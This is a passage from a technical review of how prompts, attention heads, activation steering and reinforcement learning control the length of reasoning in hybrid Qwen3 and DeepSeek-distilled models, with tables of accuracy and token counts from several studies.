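The two formats without an empty block provide less evidence about "Okay", because Qwen3 reasons by default when the template adds nothing and would probably have scored about as well on those prompts without the word. Testing an opening think tag followed by some other word would have shown whether Think mode needs "Okay". None of the five formats removes the blank line while keeping the closing tag, so only the attention measurements distinguish the blank line from the rest of the empty block.

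The number of reflection words was an unreliable guide to accuracy. On MATH-500, adding "Okay" to the No-Think prompt closed 80% of the accuracy gap between No-Think and Think modes but only 40% of the gap in reflection words. On GPQA, it closed 42% of the accuracy gap and 78% of the gap in reflection words.

### The Mid-Think prompt

Since an empty block followed by "Okay" gave results between the two modes, Yang and colleagues turned the combination into a method for getting medium-length reasoning without training. They called it Mid-Think. The prompt and reply consist of these pieces, in order:

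| Piece | Written by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker, question, end marker | template and user | the user's turn |
| Start marker, the word "assistant", newline | template | start of the reply |
| Opening think tag | prompt | begins the empty block |
| Blank line | prompt | fills the empty block |
| Closing think tag | prompt | ends the empty block |
| Blank line | prompt | suppresses reasoning |
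| The word "reason" in angle brackets | prompt | marks the start of new reasoning |
| Newline | prompt | separates the tag from the text |
| "Okay" | prompt | triggers reasoning |
| Reasoning | model | works through the problem |
| Closing "reason" tag | model | ends the reasoning |
| Answer | model | gives the result |

Qwen3 has no special token for the "reason" tag, so the model processes it as ordinary text. The tag's wording matters little; Yang and colleagues got similar results when they replaced it with "begin" or "less think".

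The next table shows accuracy and the average length of the whole reply in tokens. The last column gives the length of Mid-Think replies as a share of the length in Think mode.

| Model and benchmark | No-Think | Mid-Think | Think | Share of Think length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 86.3%, 899 | 92.1%, 2,590 | 94.4%, 4,904 | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME | 22.9%, 4,085 | 58.7%, 10,862 | 74.4%, 15,792 | 69% |
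| Qwen3-14B, GPQA | 39.4%, 1,211 | 53.9%, 1,763 | 63.1%, 7,799 | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B, LiveCodeBench | 46.8%, 509 | 62.7%, 2,147 | 72.3%, 8,959 | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 83.2%, 1,013 | 92.3%, 2,753 | 94.6%, 5,557 | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench | 40.8%, 760 | 49.7%, 2,212 | 65.9%, 9,931 | 22% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH-500 | 87.2%, 898 | 92.0%, 3,007 | 94.0%, 5,099 | 59% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, MATH-500 | 75.6%, 1,047 | 89.4%, 3,333 | 90.6%, 4,031 | 83% |
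| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 60.8%, 1,045 | 72.6%, 2,062 | 85.6%, 4,345 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 68.2%, 718 | 74.6%, 1,655 | 86.8%, 3,957 | 42% |

Mid-Think always fell between No-Think and Think in both length and accuracy, including on code and in models outside the Qwen3 family. It recovered 92% of the accuracy gap between the two modes in Phi-4-mini-reasoning, but only 34% in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. Yang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model puts more emphasis on the closing tag and its blank line, but this is a guess because they did not report attention ratios for that model.

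### Comparison with truncated reasoning

Medium accuracy from a medium number of tokens is not much of an achievement if cutting the reasoning short does equally well. To check, Yang and colleagues let the model write its full reasoning, kept only the first 10 to 60%, closed the think block and had the model answer. They claim that Mid-Think lies on or above the curve of accuracy against reply length that these cuts produce.

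Their figures for Qwen3-14B support the claim, but the advantage is clear only on GPQA. The last column below gives the estimated accuracy of truncation at the same reply length, interpolated linearly between the two nearest points on the curve.

| Benchmark | Word in the tag | Mid-Think length | Mid-Think accuracy | Truncation at that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | reason | 2,590 | 92.1% | 92.4% |
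| MATH-500 | less think | 2,655 | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| MATH-500 | begin | 2,806 | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| AIME | less think | 10,748 | 61.1% | 58.4% |
| AIME | reason | 10,862 | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| AIME | begin | 11,717 | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| GPQA | reason | 1,763 | 53.9% | 41.5% |
| GPQA | less think | 2,073 | 50.4% | 41.6% |
| GPQA | begin | 2,160 | 50.4% | 41.6% |

On MATH-500, truncating the reasoning to 40% of its length scored 92.2% with 2,473 tokens, marginally better than Mid-Think's 92.1% with 2,590. The other two tags were slightly above the truncation curve, by at most four problems in 500. On AIME, two tags were on the curve and one was 2.7 points above it. Mid-Think did a little better with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, scoring 92.3% with 2,753 tokens, where truncation would have scored about 90.5%.

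On GPQA, Mid-Think beat truncation by 9 to 12 points. Truncation would have needed about 6,200 tokens to reach 53.9%, three and a half times as many as Mid-Think used. The gap was partly due to truncation doing badly, scoring 41.5% when it kept 10% of the reasoning and only 42.0% when it kept 30%. Truncation probably stops the model in the middle of an argument, whereas Mid-Think lets it finish a shorter one.

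How the reasoning is cut off may also matter. Yang and colleagues closed the block abruptly. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", instead ended capped Qwen3 reasoning with the sentence Qwen provides for this purpose. A truncation curve made that way might be higher.

Proportional truncation is useful only for comparison, because the model has to generate its full reasoning before one can know where to cut it. The practical alternative is a fixed token cap, and Mid-Think did better than that on MATH-500 with Qwen3-14B. With a cap of 2,000 reasoning tokens, the model reached 89.6% accuracy and its replies averaged 2,673 tokens. It needed a cap of 5,000 to match Mid-Think's accuracy, and its replies then averaged 4,136 tokens, so Mid-Think used 37% fewer tokens. Prompting the model to reason briefly gave 91.2% accuracy with replies averaging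 3,131 tokens.

A fixed cap allows easy and hard problems the same number of tokens, while a proportional cut leaves more for the hard ones. This probably explains why the proportional cut did about as well as Mid-Think on this benchmark and the fixed cap did not. Yang and colleagues compared Mid-Think with fixed caps on only one model and one benchmark, so their claim that it consistently beats them goes further than the evidence.

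### Where the triggers come from

Yang and colleagues argue that "Okay" became a trigger because so much of the reasoning in the training data begins with it. They tested this on a model trained on reasoning that begins differently.

In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built DASD-4B-Thinking by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on reasoning written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They replaced gpt-oss's delimiters with think tags. The model therefore has Qwen3's architecture and the familiar tags, but it learned its reasoning from text that typically opens with "We need to". Examples appear in *DASD stage1*, a public subset of the training data.

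In this model, attention shifted from "Okay" to "We". Yang and colleagues then tried "We" as the trigger in Mid-Think prompts, both for DASD-4B-Thinking and for Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500, accuracy and reply length were:

| Model | No-Think | Mid-Think with "We" | Mid-Think with "Okay" | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASD-4B-Thinking | 82.4%, 2,219 | 88.8%, 2,796 | not reported | 90.8%, 3,516 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2%, 1,013 | 82.2%, 1,104 | 92.3%, 2,753 | 94.6%, 5,557 |

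"We" worked as a trigger in DASD-4B-Thinking, which had learned from "We need to", but not in Qwen3-8B, where Mid-Think fell back to No-Think level. Because the two models share an architecture, this is good evidence that training determines which word acts as the trigger. "Okay" was not tested on DASD-4B-Thinking. If it had also lengthened that model's replies, the word would have an effect beyond matching the usual opening.

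The empty think block also shortened replies less in DASD-4B-Thinking (37%) than in Qwen3-8B (82%). Yan and colleagues kept only training examples that contained reasoning, so their fine-tuning never paired an empty block with a short answer, which may explain the difference.

Anyone who wants to use Mid-Think on a new model therefore has to find out how that model usually begins its reasoning. The trigger can change even between generations of one model family. *Local Residual Controllers for Thinking-Mode Entry in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that on Qwen3.5-4B, adding "Okay" leaves the model's next-token predictions far from those of Think mode.

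### Training with Mid-Think prompts

Yang and colleagues also used Mid-Think prompts during reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 mathematics problems or 5,000 science questions. GRPO samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Shorter replies cut the training time for Qwen3-8B from 54 to 46 hours.

After Mid-Think training, Qwen3-8B scored 72.4% on AIME and 61.1% on GPQA in Think mode, against 69.8% and 58.5% after the same training with Think prompts. The untrained model had already scored 71.6% and 60.9%, so most of the difference comes from the decline after training with Think prompts, though the study's abstract presents it as an improvement. The limit of 16,384 tokens per reply during training may have contributed to that decline, since the untrained model's replies to AIME problems averaged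 16,847 tokens. Qwen3-4B gained a little more on GPQA, rising from 53.2% to 55.3% after Mid-Think training. On MATH-500, both models scored slightly lower after Mid-Think training than before it.

### Tokens and attention change together

The study shows that attention to the two trigger tokens correlates with reply length, but it does not show that the attention causes replies to be long or short, because every change to the prompt altered both the tokens and the attention.

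"Okay" could lengthen the reasoning in at least two ways. Later tokens might keep attending to it, so that it influences the model directly throughout the reply. Or it might directly affect only the next few words. A model that has just written "Okay" is likely to continue with something like "let me work through this", and that text may be enough to keep the reasoning going. In that case, the attention on "Okay" could be a by-product. The failure of "We" on Qwen3-8B fits either explanation, since "We" is also a natural way to begin a short, direct solution.

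To separate these explanations, an experiment must change the attention without changing the text, or change the word while keeping the text after it fixed. Yang and colleagues did neither, but later experiments have done both. Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to the tags and blank lines of the empty block, which moved Qwen3's predictions most of the way to Think mode. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Opening* that the first word of the reasoning still affects its length when the next 199 tokens stay the same.

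### One intermediate setting

Mid-Think adds one level between No-Think and Think, and the user cannot adjust it. Yang and colleagues call the method fine-grained when comparing it with token caps, but they acknowledge in their limitations section that it cannot reach arbitrary levels, such as 10% or 70% of the full reasoning. Changing the wording of the tag doesn't provide such levels either. "Less think" gave longer replies than "reason" on MATH-500 and GPQA, and slightly shorter ones on AIME.

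The same prompt also does not give a predictable length. Mid-Think replies ranged from 22% to 83% of the Think length, depending on the model and the task. For Qwen3-14B, they were 69% of the Think length on AIME and 23% on GPQA. The number of reflection words varied even more. On GPQA, Mid-Think replies from Qwen3-14B contained 8% as many as its Think replies, while Qwen3-8B's replies after an empty block followed by "Okay" contained 78% as many. A user who needed replies of about half the usual length would have to measure the effect separately for each model and type of question.

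It is also unclear whether individual replies are of medium length, because Yang and colleagues report average lengths but not their distribution. Qwen3-8B could have reasoned at length on some problems and hardly at all on others. If it had switched fully into Think mode on a random 38% of MATH-500 problems and stayed in No-Think mode on the rest, the average length would have been the same 2,753 tokens, but accuracy would have been only about 87.6%. It actually scored 92.3%, which rules out random switching. The model might still have switched selectively, reasoning at length only on the problems that needed it.

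## The empty think block in Qwen3 and why No-Think mode leaks

An empty think block makes Qwen3's replies much shorter, but the model still does some reasoning in its answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as reasoning leaking into No-Think mode. In one example, Qwen3-8B attempts a geometry problem from AIME 2024 with an empty think block. It works through numbered steps, writes "Wait — this is not correct" and ends with a wrong answer, 51. In Think mode, it finds the correct answer, 113.

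Wang and colleagues measured the leakage by comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a reasoning mode. The table shows the average reply length in tokens, with the total number of reflection words in brackets.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, No-Think | Qwen3-8B, Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 703 (0) | 958 (646) | 4,384 (83,703) |
| AIME 2024 | 1,729 (0) | 4,062 (184) | 11,395 (12,184) |
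| GPQA | 775 (0) | 1,365 (616) | 7,451 (66,152) |

No-Think replies contained less than 2% as many reflection words as Think replies, so the leakage is small by that measure, but the replies were still 18 to 36% as long. The comparison with Qwen2.5 is weaker evidence, because the two models differ in much more than their training for hybrid thinking, and Qwen3 solved far more of the problems. The counts are also unstable, as a second run with Qwen3-8B produced 24 reflection words on AIME 2024 instead of 184.

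Wang and colleagues also used another model, gpt-oss-20b, to classify the replies, and it found reasoning outside the think block in 92 to 100% of No-Think replies from three Qwen3 models. Reflection words can't account for all of these classifications, because 24 words can appear in at most 24 replies and AIME 2024 alone has 30 problems. gpt-oss-20b may have counted ordinary step-by-step working as reasoning, and the prompt in the geometry example explicitly requested such working. But in a later test it found no reasoning in replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also ran to hundreds of tokens, so its criterion is unclear.

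### Training the two modes apart

To find out how leakage arises, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples. They trained one model only on examples with reasoning, another only on direct answers, and a hybrid on a mixture of about five to four. On MATH-500, the hybrid's No-Think replies averaged 2,971 tokens, against 430 for the direct-answer model. In Think mode, the hybrid closely matched the model trained only on reasoning, so the interference mostly affected No-Think mode. It also raised No-Think accuracy, which was 77.4% for the hybrid and 53.1% for the direct-answer model.

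On AIME 2024, the hybrid's No-Think replies averaged only 854 tokens and contained one reflection word in total. However, the length and accuracy are identical to those listed for a different model in the study's appendix, so these figures may be a copying error.

Wang and colleagues then varied the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are the effects on its No-Think replies to MATH-500:

| Change in training | Average length | Accuracy |
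|---|---|---|
| From 20,000 to 140,000 examples | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Different questions for the two modes instead of the same ones (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
| Twice as many direct answers as reasoning examples, instead of half as many (80,000) | 1,121 → 761 | 62.5% → 66.8% |
| Reasoning first and then both modes, instead of both from the start (20,000) | 2,214 → 871 | 60.1% → 47.3% |
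| The same change with 140,000 examples | 776 → 586 | 63.9% → 63.6% |

Accuracy in Think mode moved by at most 3.4 points in these comparisons. More data and more direct answers shortened No-Think replies without making them worse. Training on reasoning first gave much worse results with small datasets, and this disadvantage disappeared only with 140,000 examples. Using different questions for the two modes made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B at the same data size.

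The recommended recipe combines 140,000 examples with reasoning-first training. Compared with mixed training on 80,000 examples, it cut No-Think replies on MATH-500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with no loss of accuracy. On MMLU-STEM, which consists of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, length fell from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 60.6%. The leaked reasoning had evidently been helping the model answer correctly. Wang and colleagues describe the recipe as maintaining accuracy, but it did not do so on MMLU-STEM.

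The recipe also made the model's direct answers less accurate on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.4% before this training, with 641 tokens and no reflection words, and 63.6% afterward in No-Think mode.

### Separate MLPs, shared attention

Each transformer layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the vector at each position separately. The same group argued in *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) that leakage persists partly because both modes use the same MLPs. They therefore gave every layer two MLPs, one for each mode. The software looks for the last "think" or "no think" flag in the prompt and uses the corresponding MLPs for the whole reply. Each training example updates the MLPs for its own mode and the components both modes share, including attention. The resulting model has about 1.67 times as many parameters but needs no more computation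 per token.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on 27,000 examples with reasoning and 27,000 with direct answers. A much larger Qwen3 model wrote the direct answers in No-Think mode, and the researchers discarded any that were wrong, too long or contained reflection words. The table shows AIME 2024 results, using No-Think mode for every model that has it.

| Model | Accuracy | Average length | Reflection words per reply |
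|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, as released | 23.3% | 12,506 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the starting model | 63.3% | 9,932 | 2.06 |
| Starting model after ordinary fine-tuning | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Starting model with separate MLPs | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the separate MLPs halved reply length and cut reflection words by a factor of 17. It is less clear whether they leak less than the released hybrid. In this table, the released model wrote fewer reflection words than they did but three times as many tokens. Another table in the same study lists the released model at 2.54 reflection words and an average of 4,636 tokens per reply, which would make it leakier than the separate MLPs by one measure and similar by the other.

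The choice of training data also had a large effect. When Wang and colleagues trained the separate-MLP model on an easier dataset, its No-Think accuracy on AIME 2024 was 14.0% instead of 44.7%. On Qwen2.5-7B, they report a gain of 22.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning. But the baseline was probably the same model as in the 2025 study, trained on the older data, because its MATH-500 scores match that study's to the second decimal place. If so, the architecture can't account for the whole gain.

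Some leakage remained after the separation, and the amount varied with the starting model. On AIME 2024, No-Think replies averaged 1,329 tokens when the researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 4,101 from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 5,597 from the hybrid Qwen3-4B. They suggest that reasoning habits persist in the shared attention, but they didn't test this, and the starting models also differ in size and ability. Their design isn't well suited to studying how attention sets the mode, because the software already signals the mode through its choice of MLPs.

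### The heads that read the block

In an ordinary Qwen3 model, the empty think block can influence the reply only through attention. The block comes after the question, so the causal mask prevents it from changing anything computed at the question's positions, and an MLP cannot move information between positions. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) checked 541 prompts on four Qwen3 models and found that the user's text begins at the same position in both modes, so a shift in position does not change how the model processes the question either.

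*When Thinking Backfires* (2025), a study of harmful requests, found that many heads attend to the area of the block when the model processes the first token of its reply. This finding covers only one position, immediately after the block. In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues published measurements over the first 2,048 tokens of replies by Qwen3-8B, 4B and 1.7B to 90 AIME problems. For each head, they added up the attention on the block's four tokens and averaged it across the reply.

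About 90% of heads gave the empty think block less than 1% of their attention. Only seven heads in each of the two larger models, and five in the smallest, gave it at least 10%. The highest value in Qwen3-8B was 64%, for head 23 in layer 4 (written L4H23), followed by 25% for L18H19 and 18% for L12H4.

To find out whether the model uses this attention, Zhu and colleagues blocked it and measured how far the model moved towards Think mode. Their main measure is an activation shift, also called α but unrelated to the α of an attention bias. They ran the original model over the same stored replies after a Think prompt and after a No-Think prompt, and averaged the residual stream over all reply tokens. Let **v** be the Think average minus the No-Think average, and let **δ** be the change in the No-Think average caused by an intervention. Then

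α = (**δ** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**).

No-Think mode has α = 0 and Think mode has α = 1. The measure ignores any change at right angles to **v**. For example, if **v** = (2, 0) and **δ** = (1, 3), then α = 0.5, although most of the change is at right angles to the difference between the modes. The researchers used the middle layer, which is layer 18 in the two larger models and layer 14 in the smallest.

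They combined this with the KL measure *R*<sub>KL</sub> described earlier, which is the percentage of the gap between No-Think and Think predictions that an intervention closes. Each cell below shows α followed by *R*<sub>KL</sub>.

| Intervention on the original model | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block deleted from the prompt | 1.03, 93% | 1.11, 88% | 1.08, 92% |
| Attention to the block removed in all heads | 1.11, 89% | 1.17, 85% | 1.13, 90% |
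| Removed in the 5% of heads that attend to it most | 0.78, 72% | 0.88, 74% | 0.66, 77% |
| Removed in a random 5% of heads | 0.03, 3% | 0.04, 6% | 0.02, 3% |
| Removed in the 1% of heads that attend to it most | 0.59, 53% | 0.56, 42% | 0.11, 25% |
| Removed in a random 1% of heads | 0.00, 0% | 0.00, 1% | 0.00, 0% |

Blocking attention to the empty think block in all heads had nearly the same effect as deleting the block, even though its tokens stayed in the prompt. This is good evidence that the model's internal mode depends on attending to the block throughout the reply. In Qwen3-8B, 58 of the 1,152 heads accounted for most of the effect. Random damage is unlikely to explain this, since the largest shift from five random sets of 58 heads was only 0.14.

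The deletion run probably falls short of 100% because the Think prompt used for comparison also contained an opening think tag and a newline. Values of α slightly above 1 mean only that the model's activations moved a little further in the Think direction than they do in Think mode, not that the model was thinking harder.

The weak result for the top 1% of heads in Qwen3-1.7B may be partly due to measuring α at layer 14. At this size, 1% is only four or five heads, and the three heads that mattered most in a later experiment are in layers 16, 19 and 20. Blocking a head cannot change earlier layers, so measurements at layer 14 cannot show any effect of those three. *R*<sub>KL</sub> avoids this problem because it uses the model's final predictions. At 25%, it was still well below the 42% and 53% for the larger models, which suggests that the smallest model also relies on a larger share of its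 heads.

### Fixed text and generated length

The knockouts changed the model's internal state and next-token predictions while it processed stored replies. The model did not generate text in any of Zhu and colleagues' attention experiments, including those in the appendices, so it remains unknown whether blocking these heads would make No-Think replies longer.

The effect on length may be smaller than the effect on α. The modes differ most at the first token of the reply, where the KL divergence was 17 to 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Over the following tokens it averaged only 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token. The knockout doesn't change the first prediction, so a model generating freely under it would still tend to begin its reply as it does in No-Think mode, and those first words might keep the rest short.

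The small divergence after the first token also shows that the two modes make similar predictions when they continue the same No-Think reply. An *R*<sub>KL</sub> of 72% means the intervention closed 72% of this small gap. The gap could still matter if it is concentrated at a few decisive positions, such as where the model either writes "Wait" or gives its final answer, but an average cannot show this.

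In the Mid-Think experiments, adding "Okay" after an intact empty think block made Qwen3-8B reason much more, even though the reply could still attend to the block. Attending to the block may help keep a model in No-Think mode once it has started a direct answer, but it may not be enough to stop the model from reasoning when the reply starts differently.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) ran the closest test in live generation, switching off about 5 to 10 attention heads of Qwen3-8B in No-Think mode. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 36.6% on AIME 2024 and from 44.9% to 49.4% on GPQA, but fell from 67.4% to 61.4% on AMC problems. The result is weak evidence about the effect of attention to the empty think block, because the researchers did not choose the heads by their attention to the block and removed everything those heads contributed. A more direct test would start two No-Think replies with the same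 few words, mask attention to the empty think block in one of them, and compare their lengths.

### Reinforcement learning in No-Think mode

Zhu and colleagues studied these heads to answer a different question. Developers often train hybrid models by reinforcement learning in No-Think mode and report better reasoning. This training could teach new skills or, because both modes share the same weights, simply let more of the existing Think behaviour through. Zhu and colleagues call the second possibility thinking leakage.

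They trained the three Qwen3 models with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer, and tested them on 90 AIME problems. Qwen3-8B's No-Think accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. All three models also became more like their own Think modes:

| Model | Average length | Reflection words per reply | Think win rate after training | α after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 94% | 0.56 |
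| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 86% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 84% | 0.21 |

To compute the win rate, the researchers scored each reply by how much more probable it was under the original model after a Think prompt than after a No-Think prompt. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a reply from the trained model scored higher than a No-Think reply from the original, so it starts at 50%. The trained models were still far from full Think mode, in which replies averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens with 120 to 130 reflection words, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 74%.

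The shift passed through the heads that attend to the block. When Zhu and colleagues patched single heads from the trained Qwen3-8B into the original, L18H19 alone reproduced 44% of the full activation shift. L18H19 in Qwen3-4B reproduced 37%, and L19H13 in Qwen3-1.7B reproduced 54%. They measured the shift here three-quarters of the way through the network to capture the effects of heads above the middle layer.

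In all three models, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attend most to the block. Three heads drawn at random would include 0.1 of these on average. The percentages can't be read as shares of responsibility, because they sum to 250% across all the heads tested in Qwen3-8B and some heads pushed the model away from Think mode.

High attention to the block did not always mean a large effect. L4H23, which gives the block 64% of its attention, was not among the top three. The block may serve partly as an attention sink for this head, or the head may matter for the original No-Think mode without having changed much in training.

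Patching also does not show whether training changed where these heads attend or what they copy. Zhu and colleagues report attention to the block only for the original models, so their results do not establish that training weakened that attention.

### Exchanging activations and scaling the update

Two other experiments by Zhu and colleagues let the models write, so they give better evidence about length. In one, the researchers exchanged part of the residual stream between the original Qwen3-8B and the trained version. Both models processed the same tokens, but only one chose the next token. At nearly every layer, the researchers replaced eight dimensions of that model's residual stream with those of the other model. They had selected these dimensions in advance as the ones that best separate the original model's two modes.

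| Model writing the reply | Component replaced | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 18.9% | 2,700 |
| Trained | none | 41.1% | 7,000 |
| Trained | the eight Think dimensions | 24.4% | 4,200 |
| Trained | eight dimensions of largest overall variation | 36.1% | 6,200 |
| Trained | eight random dimensions | 41.7% | 6,900 |
| Original | the eight Think dimensions | 30.0% | 4,500 |

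Restoring the original values in the Think dimensions removed 75% of the accuracy gain and 65% of the added length. Putting the trained values into the original model transferred half of the gain. The controls had much smaller effects, so the result depends on which dimensions are changed.

In another knockout condition, the researchers replaced only the direction between the average Think and No-Think activations. This removed just 22% of the gain, no more than the control with the largest overall variation did. The activation shift α measures movement along the same kind of direction, so a large α is a useful sign that the internal mode has changed but a poor basis for predicting how the replies will change.

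In the other experiment, they exaggerated what training had done. If *W*<sub>0</sub> stands for the original weights and Δ*W* for the change made by training, they ran the model with weights *W*<sub>0</sub> + *c*Δ*W* for values of *c* above 1. These are the results in No-Think mode for the final version of Qwen3-8B:

| *c* | Accuracy | Average length | Replies finished within 32,768 tokens | Replies with a closing think tag |
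|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 7,700 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 57.2% | 10,500 | 97% | 6% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 14,200 | 90% | 19% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 19,200 | 82% | 51% |
| 4 | 61.1% | 24,700 | 59% | 54% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 28,400 | 34% | 41% |

Accuracy approached the Think-mode score of 74% but never passed it. When *c* was above 3, many replies hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

In No-Think mode, the template has already closed the think block, and the reward doesn't depend on the closing tag. The original model didn't write a closing tag in any of 1,260 No-Think replies. Scaled models, including those from an earlier stage of training, wrote one in 443 of 2,520 replies, exactly once each and never with an opening tag. The tag appeared at a median of 91% of the way through the reply, compared with 92% in Think mode, and the text after it usually opened with the words that most often begin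 a Think-mode answer. This looks much more like the return of a format the model learned before this training than a new skill that resembles thinking. However, the extreme weights are far outside the range of normal training, and the unscaled model wrote no closing tags.

### Why the reward favours Think-like replies

A reward for correct answers can push a model towards Think mode even if it doesn't explicitly reward reasoning. Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each of 256 questions from the original Qwen3-8B and divided the replies into groups of five, as in training. Within a group, correct replies were on average 3.0 percentile points more Think-like than wrong ones.

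GRPO's reward scaling adds to this. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of +1 and −1 and five replies per group, a correct reply gets a weight of +1.79 if it is the only correct one and +0.45 if it is one of four. Lone correct replies tend to come from harder questions, and they were more Think-like, with a win rate of 57.8% against 40.5%.

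The researchers tested whether such small differences could change the model. One update with the real weights raised α by 0.0075. When they shuffled the weights within each group, α fell by 0.0022, and when they reinforced all replies equally, it rose by only 0.0006. The change in α therefore depended on which replies the update reinforced. This explains the start of training better than its later course, because the replies change as the model does.

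Developers had encountered the same incentive when training models to choose their own mode. *Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) describes earlier work in which models earned the higher reward for a No-Think reply by closing the think block immediately and then reasoning in the answer. AdaptThink limited the length of No-Think replies to discourage this. Another method had no such limit, and its No-Think replies became nearly as long as its Think replies.

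### Steering the reply towards Think mode

Liu and Honavar published their own test of thinking leakage in September 2026, shortly before Zhu and colleagues. They used three different methods to train Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, a hybrid model from another developer. They then took each trained model's shift towards Think mode and subtracted it at layer 20. In the nine trained versions that had improved and shifted towards Think mode, the subtraction removed 42 to 79% of the accuracy gain. Subtracting along a random direction had essentially no effect. Two other versions had become worse in training and shifted away from Think mode. Reversing that shift improved them, which would not happen if the intervention simply damaged the model.

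Neither study attributes the whole gain to leakage. Zhu and colleagues steered the original Qwen3-8B to use roughly as many reflection words as the trained model, but it reached only 29% accuracy on AIME, compared with 43% for the trained model. Training apparently also taught the model to use its reasoning more efficiently, or improved something else that the steering directions do not capture.

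Steering can also give graded control of length during generation. Both groups added multiples of a Think direction to the residual stream at every token of a No-Think reply. A strength of 1 adds the full average difference between the modes.

| Experiment with Qwen3-8B | Strength | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, layer 18 | 0 | 18.9% | 2,800 |
| | 0.25 | 20.0% | 3,600 |
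| | 0.5 | 28.9% | 6,200 |
| | 0.75 | 46.7% | 9,200 |
| | 1 | 60.0% | 15,800 |
| Liu and Honavar, layer 20 | 0 | 17.8% | 4,268 |
| | 0.5 | 23.1% | 4,940 |
| | 1 | 33.5% | 6,850 |
| | 1.5 | 43.5% | 10,773 |
| | 2 | 45.1% | 14,587 |

Length rose steadily in both experiments, but the same strength setting had very different effects. The experiments used different layers, problems and estimates of the direction, so anyone adopting the method would have to calibrate it for their own setting. At a strength of 1 in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, 24% of replies hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. The intervention adds a vector directly to the residual stream, so its success does not show that changing attention to the empty block would give the same control.

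The direction matters as well as the strength. Liu and Honavar derived another direction from the finished solutions that the model writes after reasoning in Think mode. Adding it to No-Think replies from Qwen3-8B cut their average length from 4,268 to 2,057 tokens, while accuracy fell from 17.8% to 15.9%. The steered replies had the concise style of those solutions but lacked the reasoning that normally comes before them.

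## The first word of the reasoning

The attention knockouts on Qwen3's empty think block used stored replies, so they could not show an effect on length. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a test that blocked attention to a different token, the first word of the reasoning, while the model was writing. The length of the reasoning changed. The test used three distillations of DeepSeek-R1, two built on Qwen models (Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-7B for short) and one on a Llama model (Llama-8B).

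### Long and short openings

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, compared the 100 shortest and 100 longest replies that Qwen-7B gave to MATH-500 problems. The short replies averaged 263 tokens and typically began their reasoning with "To" or "First", while the long ones averaged 24,389 tokens and began with "Okay" or "Alright". Easy problems could explain both the short replies and their openings, so Lin and colleagues placed "To" after the opening think tag on every question. Averaged over four benchmarks, this shortened replies by a factor of 5.4 for Qwen-7B and 3.3 for the 32-billion-parameter distillation. On demanding tasks, the two models kept 60% and 68% of their usual accuracy.

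Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, tried a range of openings on the same three models that Liu and colleagues later used. Length varied by a factor of up to 5.8 and accuracy by up to 20%, depending on the opening. The better opening depended on the question. When asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, Llama-8B opened with "First", made a carrying error and answered 116. With "Okay", it checked the sum by converting to base 10 and correctly answered 146. But when asked for the capital of Greece, Qwen-1.5B answered Athens after "The", while after "Okay" it wrote several paragraphs of doubt and answered Thessaloniki.

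The opening can also be punctuation. *Learning When to Think* (2025) reports that an ellipsis placed after the opening think tag often led R1-style models to write the closing tag, sometimes immediately and sometimes after a full derivation.

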